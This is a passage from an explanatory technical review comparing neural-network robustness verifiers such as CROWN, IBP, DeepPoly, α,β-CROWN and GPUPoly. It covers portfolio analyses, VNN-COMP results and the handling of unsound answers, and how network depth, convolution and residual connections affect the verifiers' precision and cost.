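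Comparisons between verifiers are more reliable than the scores, because every verifier received the same images. Their reliability depends on how many images two verifiers disagree on. Suppose CROWN certified every image that Fast-Lin did on the PGD-trained CNN A, plus five more. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either verifier, all five would favor the same verifier one time in 16. This result alone is weak evidence, and CROWN's lead is convincing mainly because it recurs on other networks. k-ReLU's deficit of four images on FCNN B would arise by chance one time in eight, though the run times explain it. IBP's lead of 15 images over CROWN on CNN B would arise by chance about one time in 16,000, if IBP certified every image that CROWN did. Even with a few disagreements in the other direction, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

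Li and colleagues trained only one set of weights for each architecture and training method, so a difference between CNN A and CNN B could come from the architecture or from the particular weights that training happened to find. The benchmark can't separate the two, and testing more images would not help. The PGD-trained FCNN C, for example, classified only 26% of the sample correctly, less than the much smaller FCNN A.

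### Advice that goes beyond the benchmark

For checking an existing network, the 2023 version of the survey recommends branch and bound and multi-neuron relaxations if the network is small or medium and had normal or PGD training. If the network is so large that these would need more than a day per input, it suggests IBP or randomized smoothing instead, but warns that these methods usually certify only trivial radii.

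The benchmark alone doesn't support the first recommendation. k-ReLU, its only multi-neuron verifier, certified nothing on PGD-trained networks with more than 310 neurons. Li and colleagues base the advice on newer programs that are not among the 17, such as the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN. They report that it can handle networks with up to about 100,000 neurons within several minutes if the networks have had certified training. For networks without that training, they report that complete verifiers in general can handle up to about 10,000 neurons and six layers. Both sizes are far larger than the MILP verifier could handle in the benchmark.

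Such programs succeed partly because they use bounds that are quick to compute. Branch and bound has to compute new bounds for every case it creates, so a method that takes a hundredth of a second can cover thousands of cases in the time an LP verifier needs for one. Li and colleagues describe looking for bounding methods that better balance tightness and speed as a popular way to improve complete verifiers.

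## The view that no verifier is best overall

The incomplete bound is only one part of a branch-and-bound program, so two programs with similar bounds may succeed on different inputs. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared eight such programs and other complete verifiers on 79 networks and concluded that no single algorithm is best on all of them. They argue that a verifier that solves few inputs overall can still be worth running, because it may solve some that no other verifier can. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, seems to show the opposite, since one tool has come first or joint first on nearly all of its benchmarks.

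### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

König and colleagues chose complete verifiers that had placed in the competition's top five in 2021 or 2022, or that worked with DNNV, which translates networks into each tool's format. Five of the eight run on a CPU: Marabou, the successor to Reluplex; nnenum, which computes the set of values each layer can produce; Neurify and VeriNet, which propagate linear bounds; and BaBSB, an early branch-and-bound verifier. The other three use a GPU. β-CROWN adds the constraints from branching to linear bound propagation, MN-BaB adds multi-neuron constraints like those of PRIMA, and BaDNB solves a dual problem.

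The 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks came from earlier verification research. Each tool had one hour per question and ran with its default settings, as a newcomer would use it. The CPU tools had one core and 3 GB of memory. The main comparison used 100 images per network at a radius of 0.012, or about 3/255, and a second used nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. Together they took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year. A question counted as solved if the tool either proved the input robust or found a counterexample.

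### What a verifier adds to a portfolio

A portfolio runs several verifiers on the same input and stops when one of them has an answer. König and colleagues define a verifier's marginal contribution as the number of inputs the portfolio would no longer solve without it. Suppose that, out of ten inputs, verifier A solves 1 to 7, B solves 1 to 6, and C solves only 8 and 9. The marginal contributions are then 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C.

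| Verifier | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Verifier C solves the fewest inputs on its own but adds the most to the portfolio. B alone solves nearly as many inputs as A, but removing it doesn't reduce the number the portfolio solves.

The marginal contribution undervalues verifiers that solve similar inputs. If A and B solved the same inputs, both would score zero, although the portfolio needs one of them. König and colleagues therefore also report the Shapley value, which averages what a verifier adds over every order in which someone could assemble the portfolio. When performance is measured by the number of inputs solved, this means giving each input one point and dividing it equally among the verifiers that solve it. A gets half a point for each of inputs 1 to 6 and a full point for input 7, for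 a total of 4.

The next table gives the results at radius 0.012 for ReLU networks without pooling layers, with 2,500 questions per dataset. "Added" is each tool's marginal contribution compared with other tools on the same kind of hardware.

| Verifier | MNIST solved | MNIST added | CIFAR-10 solved | CIFAR-10 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
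| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| All CPU tools together | 1,913 | | 972 | |
| β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |
| All GPU tools together | 2,308 | | 2,364 | |

On MNIST, ranking the CPU tools by the number of questions that no other tool solved almost reverses their ranking by total questions solved. β-CROWN solved the most MNIST questions of any tool, but MN-BaB or BaDNB also solved each one. BaDNB solved about half as many, including eight that no other tool solved.

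These cases fit the pattern in the example, but the numbers are small. König and colleagues mostly report marginal contributions as shares, and MN-BaB's 69% share on MNIST is 18 questions out of 26. The best single GPU tool solved 97% of the MNIST questions that the three GPU tools solved between them, and 99% on CIFAR-10. The best CPU tool solved 94% of what the full CPU portfolio solved on each dataset, even though the portfolio used five times as much computation. When the hour was split evenly between two tools, VeriNet and nnenum solved 1,817 MNIST questions, 18 more than VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

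The leader changes between datasets by much larger margins. β-CROWN beat BaDNB by 1,059 questions on MNIST but lost to it by 504 on CIFAR-10.

### Networks that the tools could not run

Most of that reversal seems to come from software compatibility. BaDNB failed on 1,312 MNIST questions, all because of errors rather than timeouts. β-CROWN had 251 errors and two timeouts on MNIST, and about 750 errors and 20 timeouts on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 error counts are approximate because they add up to roughly 100 too many per tool. König and colleagues attributed many of these errors to unsupported network structures but could not determine the cause of most others.

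The CPU tools had similar trouble, each returning an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 questions. Neurify accepts only inputs with two or four dimensions, and many of the MNIST networks expect three. nnenum mostly ran out of memory on MNIST, and giving it ten times as much memory mainly turned those failures into timeouts. Some of the errors may come from DNNV, which also contained an older version of VeriNet than the one VeriNet's developers offered separately.

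Support was even more limited for other kinds of network. Marabou was the only CPU tool that could process max-pooling layers, and it solved 5 of 400 questions about networks with these layers on MNIST. Only MN-BaB solved any on CIFAR-10. For networks with tanh activations, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 questions on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. β-CROWN solved 319 on MNIST and 497 on CIFAR-10.

Complementarity among verifiers matters to someone who needs to verify a particular network. But most of the complementarity among the GPU tools comes from errors, which don't show how tight a verifier's bounds are, so it is little evidence of how the tools' relaxations compare.

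### Proofs and counterexamples

The totals also combine proofs and counterexamples. On MNIST, GPU tools solved 2,308 questions, 2,180 of them with a proof. On CIFAR-10, they solved 2,364, only 102 of them with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. BaDNB therefore leads on CIFAR-10 mainly because it finds more counterexamples.

König and colleagues also counted proofs separately when they compared CPU and GPU tools, adjusting for price. Renting a suitable GPU machine costs 46.9 times as much as renting the CPU machine, so they cut the GPU tools' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds. β-CROWN lost only two of its 2,247 answers on MNIST as a result. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB proved 86 inputs robust, β-CROWN proved 61, and no other tool proved more than 26. MN-BaB gave more than 1,600 answers in total, of which 16 were proofs.

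Marabou's results are better evidence that the verifiers complement each other. Over all nine radii on MNIST, it proved 9,290 inputs robust, against 17,433 for β-CROWN, but it produced 61% of the proofs that only one tool found. Among the CPU tools, its share of the marginal contributions rose steeply with the radius. Unsupported networks can't explain that rise, because the networks were the same at every radius. Marabou may simply benefit from having a full hour for hard questions, while the GPU tools have to stop after 77 seconds.

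### The annual competition

VNN-COMP compares tools set up by their own developers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describe nearly the same rules. Participants and outside researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related questions with a time limit for each. The subjects include image classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and text filters. Teams can study the benchmarks in advance and adjust their settings to each one. They choose among three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost, two with a GPU and one with 64 virtual processor cores instead.

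A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the results. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the participants form the regular track, and the others form an extended track.

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, from the team that developed β-CROWN, scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600 on the regular track. NeuralSAT, which uses a search method from logic solvers, scored 1,430.2, and PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, scored 1,228.4.

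The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 questions, and 6 extended benchmarks. These are the results on the regular benchmarks, out of 2,400 points.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
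| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. A team at Stony Brook University had the AI system Claude write it over two months. It combines zonotopes, linear bounds with optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a GPU.

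### Incorrect answers that look like tight bounds

A verifier that wrongly calls unsafe inputs robust will report a high certified accuracy, just as one with very tight bounds will. The 2025 competition had a clear example on its CIFAR-100 benchmark of 200 questions. NNV reported 190 proofs and got the full 100 points, while α,β-CROWN reported 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples and got 67.9. NNV's 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN's 29 counterexamples add up to 219, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 questions.

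Both tools kept their points because of rounding. The same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines, so a counterexample that barely works on one may fail on another. In the first scoring, a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it worked exactly on the organisers' machine. Kaulen and colleagues then rescored everything with a tolerance of one millionth. NNV now had 19 incorrect answers on CIFAR-100 and a score of zero, and α,β-CROWN came first. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may be how it reached 190. In 2026, NNV proved 93 inputs robust on this benchmark with no incorrect answers.

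SobolBox shows the problem on a larger scale. It samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if none of them breaks the property, but even a thorough search can miss counterexamples. In the first scoring for 2025, SobolBox had 1,122 accepted proofs on the regular track, more than PyRAT with 1,074, so a ranking by certified inputs would have put it third. With the tolerance, its incorrect answers rose from 55 to 437. Most of them were on a benchmark of text classifiers, where SobolBox claimed proofs for 795 of the 1,080 questions, while α,β-CROWN proved 433 and found counterexamples for the other 647.

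The α,β-CROWN team also designed a benchmark, SoundnessBench, with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. In 2025, NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs on it and CORA reported 18. After allowing for rounding, the organisers found that all 30 were wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its developers had an advantage because they designed the test.

For 2026, the organisers replaced the two scorings with one rule. A counterexample that works only within a small tolerance on the outputs still earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof. Incorrect answers still affected the ranking. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 incorrect ones on the text classifiers, and its score there fell to zero. If it had given no answer in those 86 cases, it would have finished third, just ahead of PyRAT.

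The count of incorrect answers includes invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's 955 penalties came at least partly from a late bug in the code that writes its counterexamples to a file.

### How much comes from the bounds

Nearly all the entrants are complete verifiers, or try to be, so their results also depend on how they split the problem, how well they search for counterexamples, and how fast their code runs. A higher rank is therefore not evidence of tighter bounds.

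Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately simple baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the question. It uses the same bounding library as α,β-CROWN but has no branch and bound, so comparing the two partly separates the library's contribution from that of branch and bound. SuperSimple produced 544 proofs in 2026, 27% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982.

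The share varies widely from one benchmark to another.

| Benchmark | SuperSimple proofs | α,β-CROWN proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 21 | 25 |
| Text classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 54 | 139 |
| Hard networks with certified training | 0 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 139 |

On the malware classifiers, incomplete bounds were enough for almost every proof, so that benchmark hardly distinguishes one good verifier from another. The zeros for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are partly due to selection, because the proposers had removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. Kaulen similarly chose most of the questions about networks with certified training because α,β-CROWN had needed more than 100 seconds to answer them or had failed to answer within 1,000. SuperSimple also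 ran without a GPU, so some of its failures may be due to slower hardware.

These results can therefore show that incomplete bounds alone are enough to solve some benchmarks and that search adds a great deal on others, but they can't rank CROWN against an LP or a multi-neuron verifier, since no team entered those methods without search. The 2022 competition had one incomplete entrant, CGDTest, but König and colleagues excluded it from their analysis, partly because it gave so many incorrect answers.

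### One leader on most benchmarks

The case against complementarity is that the same tool keeps winning. α,β-CROWN came first in 2025 and 2026. König and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 results and found that α,β-CROWN solved the most questions in all three categories of network, and that the other two GPU tools had a marginal contribution of zero in each.

With the tolerance for rounding, α,β-CROWN was first or joint first on all 16 regular benchmarks in 2025. Without that tolerance, NNV won on CIFAR-100 and PyRAT won by one question on a camera-movement benchmark, but two of PyRAT's proofs there were overturned when the tolerance was applied. NNV also led on an object-detection benchmark in the extended track, with 71 proofs to 61, and none of these were judged incorrect under either scoring method.

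In 2026, α,β-CROWN was first or joint first on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks and on all six extended ones. Its three defeats are weak evidence that another tool has better bounds:

- On SoundnessBench it solved 59 questions and Vibecheck 53, but its one incorrect answer cost it first place.
- On Tiny ImageNet, Vibecheck won by 178 to 177. Both had 139 proofs, and the difference was one counterexample.
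- On small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN had 123.

The last result would be a striking advance if correct, but the benchmark can't confirm it. The benchmark's proposers removed the images for which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining questions may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on two other benchmarks.

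α,β-CROWN was first or joint first on the 17 benchmarks that other people proposed, and all three of its defeats were on the seven that its own team proposed. Its success therefore doesn't seem to come from having proposed some of the benchmarks. A better objection to calling it the best overall is that many benchmarks have become too easy. It solved every question on 13 of the 24, so no other tool could have solved more there. Over the whole regular track, it left 209 of 3,373 questions without a correct answer, and ACT's uncertain proofs account for 77 of those.

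Both competition reports find that the best tools now combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. Vibecheck also combines them, so its close second place is further evidence for this approach. CPU tools could still contribute in 2022. In the category of convolutional and residual networks, Marabou, a CPU tool, solved 122 questions to β-CROWN's 312, but its marginal contribution was larger, at 36 compared with 15.

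König and colleagues think their results differ from the 2022 competition's mainly because they used 79 networks and the competition used 17. Developers' preparation for the competition probably matters at least as much. β-CROWN's failures on the study's ReLU networks were nearly all errors, which developers fix when they see a benchmark in advance. Someone with a new network doesn't get that help, and may need a second tool just because the first one can't load the file.

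## Do the rankings hold on convolutional, residual and larger networks?

Most of the evidence for the four views comes from fully connected networks and convolutional networks with a few layers. Fewer studies have compared verifiers on larger and residual networks, and their results are mixed. In the main study of this kind, DeepPoly's bounds certified more images than CROWN-IBP's on all six large residual networks. Speed rankings are much less stable and change with the architecture, the training method and the program that computes the bounds.

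### Eight verifiers built by one compiler

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison of precision and running time. They wrote a compiler, Neuton, that turns a short mathematical description of a verifier into a working program. All eight verifiers in the study therefore share the same underlying code, which removes many of the programming differences that affected the benchmark of Li and colleagues.

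Of the eight verifiers, IBP, CROWN-IBP, DeepZ and DeepPoly are familiar, and the other four are variations on them. ReuseCert stores expressions from DeepPoly's backward pass and reuses them in later layers, which saves time but loosens the bounds. SkipPoly goes back two layers at a time instead of one. PolyZono runs DeepZ and DeepPoly together and keeps the better bound for each neuron. ZID uses different methods in different parts of the network.

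The 32 networks classify MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Eighteen are fully connected, 13 are convolutional and one is residual. Seventeen were trained normally, eight with PGD, and seven with DiffAI, a form of certified training. The next table gives each verifier's average share of images certified and its typical time for a batch of ten images on four processor cores. The typical time is a geometric mean over the networks that the verifier finished within 200 seconds. The study doesn't report an average precision for CROWN-IBP or DeepZ.

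| Verifier | Mean precision | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 23% | 0.07 |
| CROWN-IBP | – | 0.41 |
| ZID | 51% | 0.59 |
| DeepZ | – | 1.11 |
| ReuseCert | 53% | 1.57 |
| SkipPoly | 74% | 2.44 |
| DeepPoly | 74% | 2.75 |
| PolyZono | 74% | 4.36 |

Of the six verifiers with a stated precision, only PolyZono is clearly a bad choice, since it was as precise as DeepPoly but slower on all 32 networks. ReuseCert is also hard to recommend, because it takes 2.7 times as long as ZID and gains two points of precision. SkipPoly's small lead over DeepPoly in the table comes from a network that it failed to finish. If that run counted as 200 seconds, SkipPoly's average would rise to about 2.8.

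PolyZono keeps the better of the DeepPoly and DeepZ bounds, so it could have certified more images than DeepPoly, but it did not do so on any of the 32 networks, including the convolutional ones. This is evidence for the older ranking of CROWN (here DeepPoly) over Fast-Lin (here DeepZ).

However, the radii in this study are very small. On normally trained CIFAR-10 networks the radius is 0.00004, about a hundredth of one brightness level, while the studies described earlier mostly used 2/255 or 8/255. Few neurons are unstable under such small changes, so DeepPoly's 74% is a poor guide to what it would certify at the usual radii. The verifiers could also differ more at those radii.

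### How ZID combines three methods

ZID runs DeepZ in the first few layers, intervals in the middle, and DeepPoly at the output. DeepZ writes each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise variables, each between −1 and 1. Every unstable ReLU adds another noise variable, so ZID switches to intervals before these expressions become too long. At the end it runs DeepPoly's backward pass once, starting from the ten output neurons instead of from every hidden neuron.

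CROWN-IBP works almost the same way as ZID but uses intervals in all the hidden layers, so ZID can start with tighter intermediate bounds. ZID was more precise than IBP on 22 of the 32 networks and no more precise on the other ten. Its position in the middle of the table is an average over both groups.

ZID's speed advantage also depends on the test. Singh, Sarita and colleagues report that it was faster than DeepZ on 28 networks, mostly with batches of 100 images. In their timings with batches of ten, it was faster on only 16. They also report that ZID was faster than DeepPoly on all 32 networks, but in the runs with ten images it crashed or ran out of memory on the residual network.

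Some other pairs of verifiers also change order in speed on convolutional networks. With batches of ten, SkipPoly was faster than DeepPoly on 17 of the 18 fully connected networks but on only three of the 13 convolutional ones. In the main timings, DeepZ was faster than DeepPoly on every fully connected network but slower on five convolutional ones. The difference was below 15% on four of those five, but on the fifth DeepZ took 115 seconds and DeepPoly took 71.

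The best number of backward steps also varies between networks. Singh, Sarita and colleagues stopped DeepPoly's backward pass after a set number of layers and looked for the point where further steps certified no more images. Some networks reached that point immediately and others only at full depth, and this could not be predicted from the training method. Stopping at that point made DeepPoly up to 139 times faster with no loss of precision.

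### Equal bounds at different speeds

The study also timed three hand-written libraries, and the speed ranking of the methods differs between them. On one normally trained convolutional network for CIFAR-10, DeepPoly was slightly faster than DeepZ in Neuton (22 seconds against 26) but took about eleven times as long in IVAN (34 seconds against 3). auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, computed the DeepPoly bounds in 2.5 seconds.

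Even IBP's ability to handle large networks depends on how a program stores its data. Neuton stores only the blocks of a matrix that contain useful entries. When Singh, Sarita and colleagues replaced this block storage with ordinary dense arrays, IBP failed on four large networks that it had previously finished in 0.3 seconds or less.

In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) give a cleaner test by comparing two programs that implement the same method. Their program, Luna, computes α-CROWN bounds in C++, and auto_LiRPA computes them in Python. Both used 20 optimisation steps with the same learning rate on 11 benchmarks from the 2025 competition. The table shows seven of these benchmarks, with Luna's figure first in each pair. The width is the average distance between the lower and upper bounds on an output, so smaller is better.

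| Benchmark | Width, GPU runs | GPU seconds | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 864 / 879 | 3.9 / 13.1 | 1.4 / 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 4.23 / 4.23 | 13.3 / 25.4 | 44.9 / 136.6 |
| Controller approximation | 43.4 / 48.4 | 5.0 / 11.9 | 3.0 / 6.6 |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 12,073 / 12,068 | 5.3 / 11.9 | 8.4 / 9.5 |
| Malware classifiers | 5.42 / 5.42 | 2.8 / 7.7 | 4.3 / 5.3 |
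| Text classifiers | 18.8 / 18.8 | 2.3 / 8.4 | 0.5 / 5.1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 293 / 303 | 14.5 / 21.2 | 18.6 / 45.0 |

The average bound widths differ by less than 4% on 10 of the 11 benchmarks. On the other, the controller benchmark, Luna's bounds are about 10% narrower. LeCates and Wu attribute such differences partly to a rule in Luna that prevents intermediate bounds from getting worse during optimisation. Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast on a GPU, so two implementations of the same method can differ in speed as much as some pairs of different methods.

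Much of Luna's advantage comes from starting faster. On tiny networks, where the calculation takes almost no time, Luna needed 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8. If we subtract these times from the CPU results, auto_LiRPA is faster on five of the 11 benchmarks, including the malware classifiers and CORA, while Luna stays well ahead on CIFAR-100. Start-up time matters for a single query, but it matters less in a branch-and-bound program, which can start once and then compute thousands of bounds.

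### Depth and convolution change the cost

The backward pass of linear bound propagation is a series of matrix multiplications. To bound all N neurons in a layer, the verifier starts with a matrix that has one row per neuron and one column for each neuron in the previous layer. It then multiplies this matrix by the weights of that earlier layer, which expresses the same N neurons in terms of the layer before it, and repeats this until it reaches the image. (The ReLU steps in between are cheap by comparison.)

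To get intermediate bounds, the verifier runs a separate backward pass from every layer, and the pass from layer ℓ takes about ℓ matrix multiplications. A network with n layers therefore needs roughly n²/2 multiplications. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N³ operations, so the total grows as n²N³, as Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) note in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. The survey of Li and colleagues gives an operation count proportional to depth, which is right for one backward pass but not for all of them together. IBP's operation count is proportional to depth, so its speed advantage grows as networks get deeper.

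Convolution reduces the cost because each neuron sees only a small window of the previous layer. If the window is W positions wide after some number of backward steps, one more step through a filter of width f and stride s makes it

(W − 1)s + f

positions wide. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, the width goes from 1 to 3, 5, 7 and so on. On feature maps of 32 by 32 positions, the first step therefore needs 9 of the 1,024 positions and the fifth needs 121. By the fifteenth step the window is 31 positions wide and covers nearly the whole map, so the saving is large in a shallow network and fades in a deep one.

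The saving in memory can determine whether the verifier runs at all. A layer with 64 feature maps of this size has 65,536 neurons, so a full matrix between two such layers has 4.3 billion entries and takes up about 17 gigabytes in single precision. Storing only the 3×3 windows takes about 0.15 gigabytes. Müller, Serre and colleagues report that standard matrix routines ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons. Lack of memory may also be why CROWN failed on the largest network in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

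This probably explains SkipPoly's results too. SkipPoly merges each ReLU with the layer before it. Neurons in a convolutional layer share one filter, but each ReLU has its own slope, so after merging the program can no longer reuse the same filter for the whole layer. Fully connected layers don't share a filter, so merging doesn't cause this problem for them.

Optimising the slopes takes even more memory. α-CROWN keeps separate slopes for each backward pass, so a neuron in an early layer has different slopes for bounding each later layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) reports that these slopes, rather than the network's weights, take up most of the memory during branch and bound. Splitting each layer's calculation across two GPUs halved peak memory but required interval bounds for some hidden layers, which loosened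 the result. A second way of splitting the data left the bounds unchanged and saved 34% to 39% of peak memory on wide fully connected networks.

Recurrent networks are extremely deep in effect because they apply the same layer once for every word in a text. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested how far verifiers could track the effect of changing one word through networks with gated recurrent layers. At a short distance, α-CROWN certified larger radii than CROWN-IBP, but it ran out of memory at about 25.5 gigabytes when the distance grew. CROWN-IBP kept running, but its radii fell from a few hundredths to a few millionths or billionths, and then to zero.

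### Skip connections add up errors

A residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a short series of ordinary layers and the shortcut carries x past them unchanged. During the backward pass, the verifier reaches the addition first. It propagates the coefficients through g as usual, copies them unchanged along the shortcut, and adds the two resulting sets at the start of the block.

The addition takes little compute, but the verifier has to wait for both branches before going further back. If it followed every route separately, the number would double with each block, reaching 65,536 after 16 blocks. Luna avoids this by counting how many branches have yet to arrive at each point and continuing only when the count reaches zero. It also passes constant terms along only one branch, because otherwise it would count them twice.

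Skip connections also affect precision. Both branches depend on the same x, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent, as it did with a − b in the first worked example. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and a block computes ReLU(x) − x. The true output lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 2], which is three times as wide. CROWN tracks x through both branches, and its bounds here are exact.

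An ordinary layer with small weights can narrow an interval, but a residual addition can't, because the width of a sum of intervals is the sum of their widths. Suppose a residual block computes x + g(x), where g halves the width of its input. Ten ordinary layers that each compute g would shrink an interval to about a thousandth of its original width, while ten residual blocks would make it about 58 times as wide, since each block multiplies the width by 1.5. We therefore expect IBP and CROWN-IBP to have more trouble with residual networks than CROWN does, unless training compensates.

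Linear bounds also get looser with depth, as in the LP study, but an architecture can be designed so that interval bounds lose very little precision. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) describes one where IBP gives the same range as the paper's own method. α-CROWN's tightness score on this architecture is at most 1.004 at every depth, so slope optimisation has almost nothing to improve.

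### Residual networks with up to a million neurons

Müller, Serre and colleagues ran DeepPoly on large networks by writing GPUPoly, a version for graphics processors that stores only the windows each neuron depends on. They compared it with CROWN-IBP on six residual networks for CIFAR-10. The percentages in the table are shares of the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images, and the times are medians per image on a 16 GB card.

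| Network | Layers | Neurons | Training | Radius | CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly | GPUPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 12 | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 0% | 85% | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 0% | 79% | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 12 | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 55% | 66% | 0.004 s |
| SkipNet18 | 18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 36% | 81% | 0.017 s |
| ResNet18 | 18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 37% | 72% | 0.017 s |
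| ResNet34 | 34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 35% | 64% | 0.035 s |

GPUPoly certified more images on all six networks. The percentages are high for the DiffAI-trained networks, but those networks classified only 32% to 37% of the images correctly. The PGD-trained networks classified 77% and 82% correctly, but they were tested at a radius about a sixteenth as large.

It's less clear that skip connections caused CROWN-IBP's poor results, because it also certified nothing on three normally trained networks without them. On three DiffAI-trained convolutional networks, it certified 59% to 62% as many images as GPUPoly. On the four DiffAI-trained residual networks, the figure was 83% for ResNetTiny and between 44% and 55% for the deeper three. The lower figures for the deeper networks fit the idea that errors add up from block to block. But these networks have three to six times as many layers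 as the convolutional ones, so depth alone could be the cause.

The study shows none of the reversals that Li and colleagues found after CROWN-IBP training. On four convolutional networks trained this way, GPUPoly certified at least as many images as CROWN-IBP, though on one of them it led by only 6 images out of 9,820. GPUPoly computes a candidate bound after each backward step, the first from only the previous layer's intervals, and keeps the best. Keeping the best bound works much like Tang's intersection of linear and interval bounds, and may be why the study shows no reversals.

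### Four orders of magnitude from training

ResNet18 has the same number of neurons in both rows of the table, but the median time falls from 397 seconds to 0.017, a factor of more than 20,000, even though the radius is larger. GPUPoly starts with a quick interval pass and skips the backward pass for neurons that the interval pass proves stable. DiffAI training makes most neurons stable, so little work remains. On the few images where this shortcut fails, running times are orders of magnitude longer, so the average time may be much higher than the median in the table.

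Hardware and programming matter even more. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly took about 41 hours on a CPU to verify one image on a DiffAI-trained ResNet18 at 8/255. GPUPoly's median time on what seems to be the same network is 17 milliseconds. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is for a single image and the other is a median, but both programs compute the same kind of bound. To reduce DeepPoly's running time, the 2021 paper's method summarises whole blocks of layers so that the backward pass can take larger steps.

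The CROWN-IBP times on residual networks in this study are also misleading, because they reflect a slow replacement program rather than the residual architecture. The original CROWN-IBP program didn't support residual networks, so Müller, Serre and colleagues wrote their own version without many of its optimisations. Their version took between 5 and 59 seconds per image on the DiffAI-trained residual networks, more than 1,000 times as long as GPUPoly. On the ten other networks, where they used the original program, CROWN-IBP was 2 to nearly 900 times faster than GPUPoly.

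### Activations other than ReLU

Many newer networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU and Swish. For a ReLU, the upper bounding line is fixed, and α-CROWN only has to choose the slope of the lower one. For a smooth function, a verifier has to choose both lines, and developers have usually had to work out suitable ones for each function by hand.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, propose a general method called SLiR. For an activation f and any slope m, the line mx + b lies above f on the interval from l to u if

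b = max over x in [l, u] of [ f(x) − mx ].

The verifier can therefore change the slope freely and shift the line up until it is valid. For some functions, including sigmoid and tanh, a formula gives the points where the maximum can occur. For others, SLiR encloses f between two piecewise linear functions and finds the maximum over their pieces, which is fast enough to repeat at every optimisation step.

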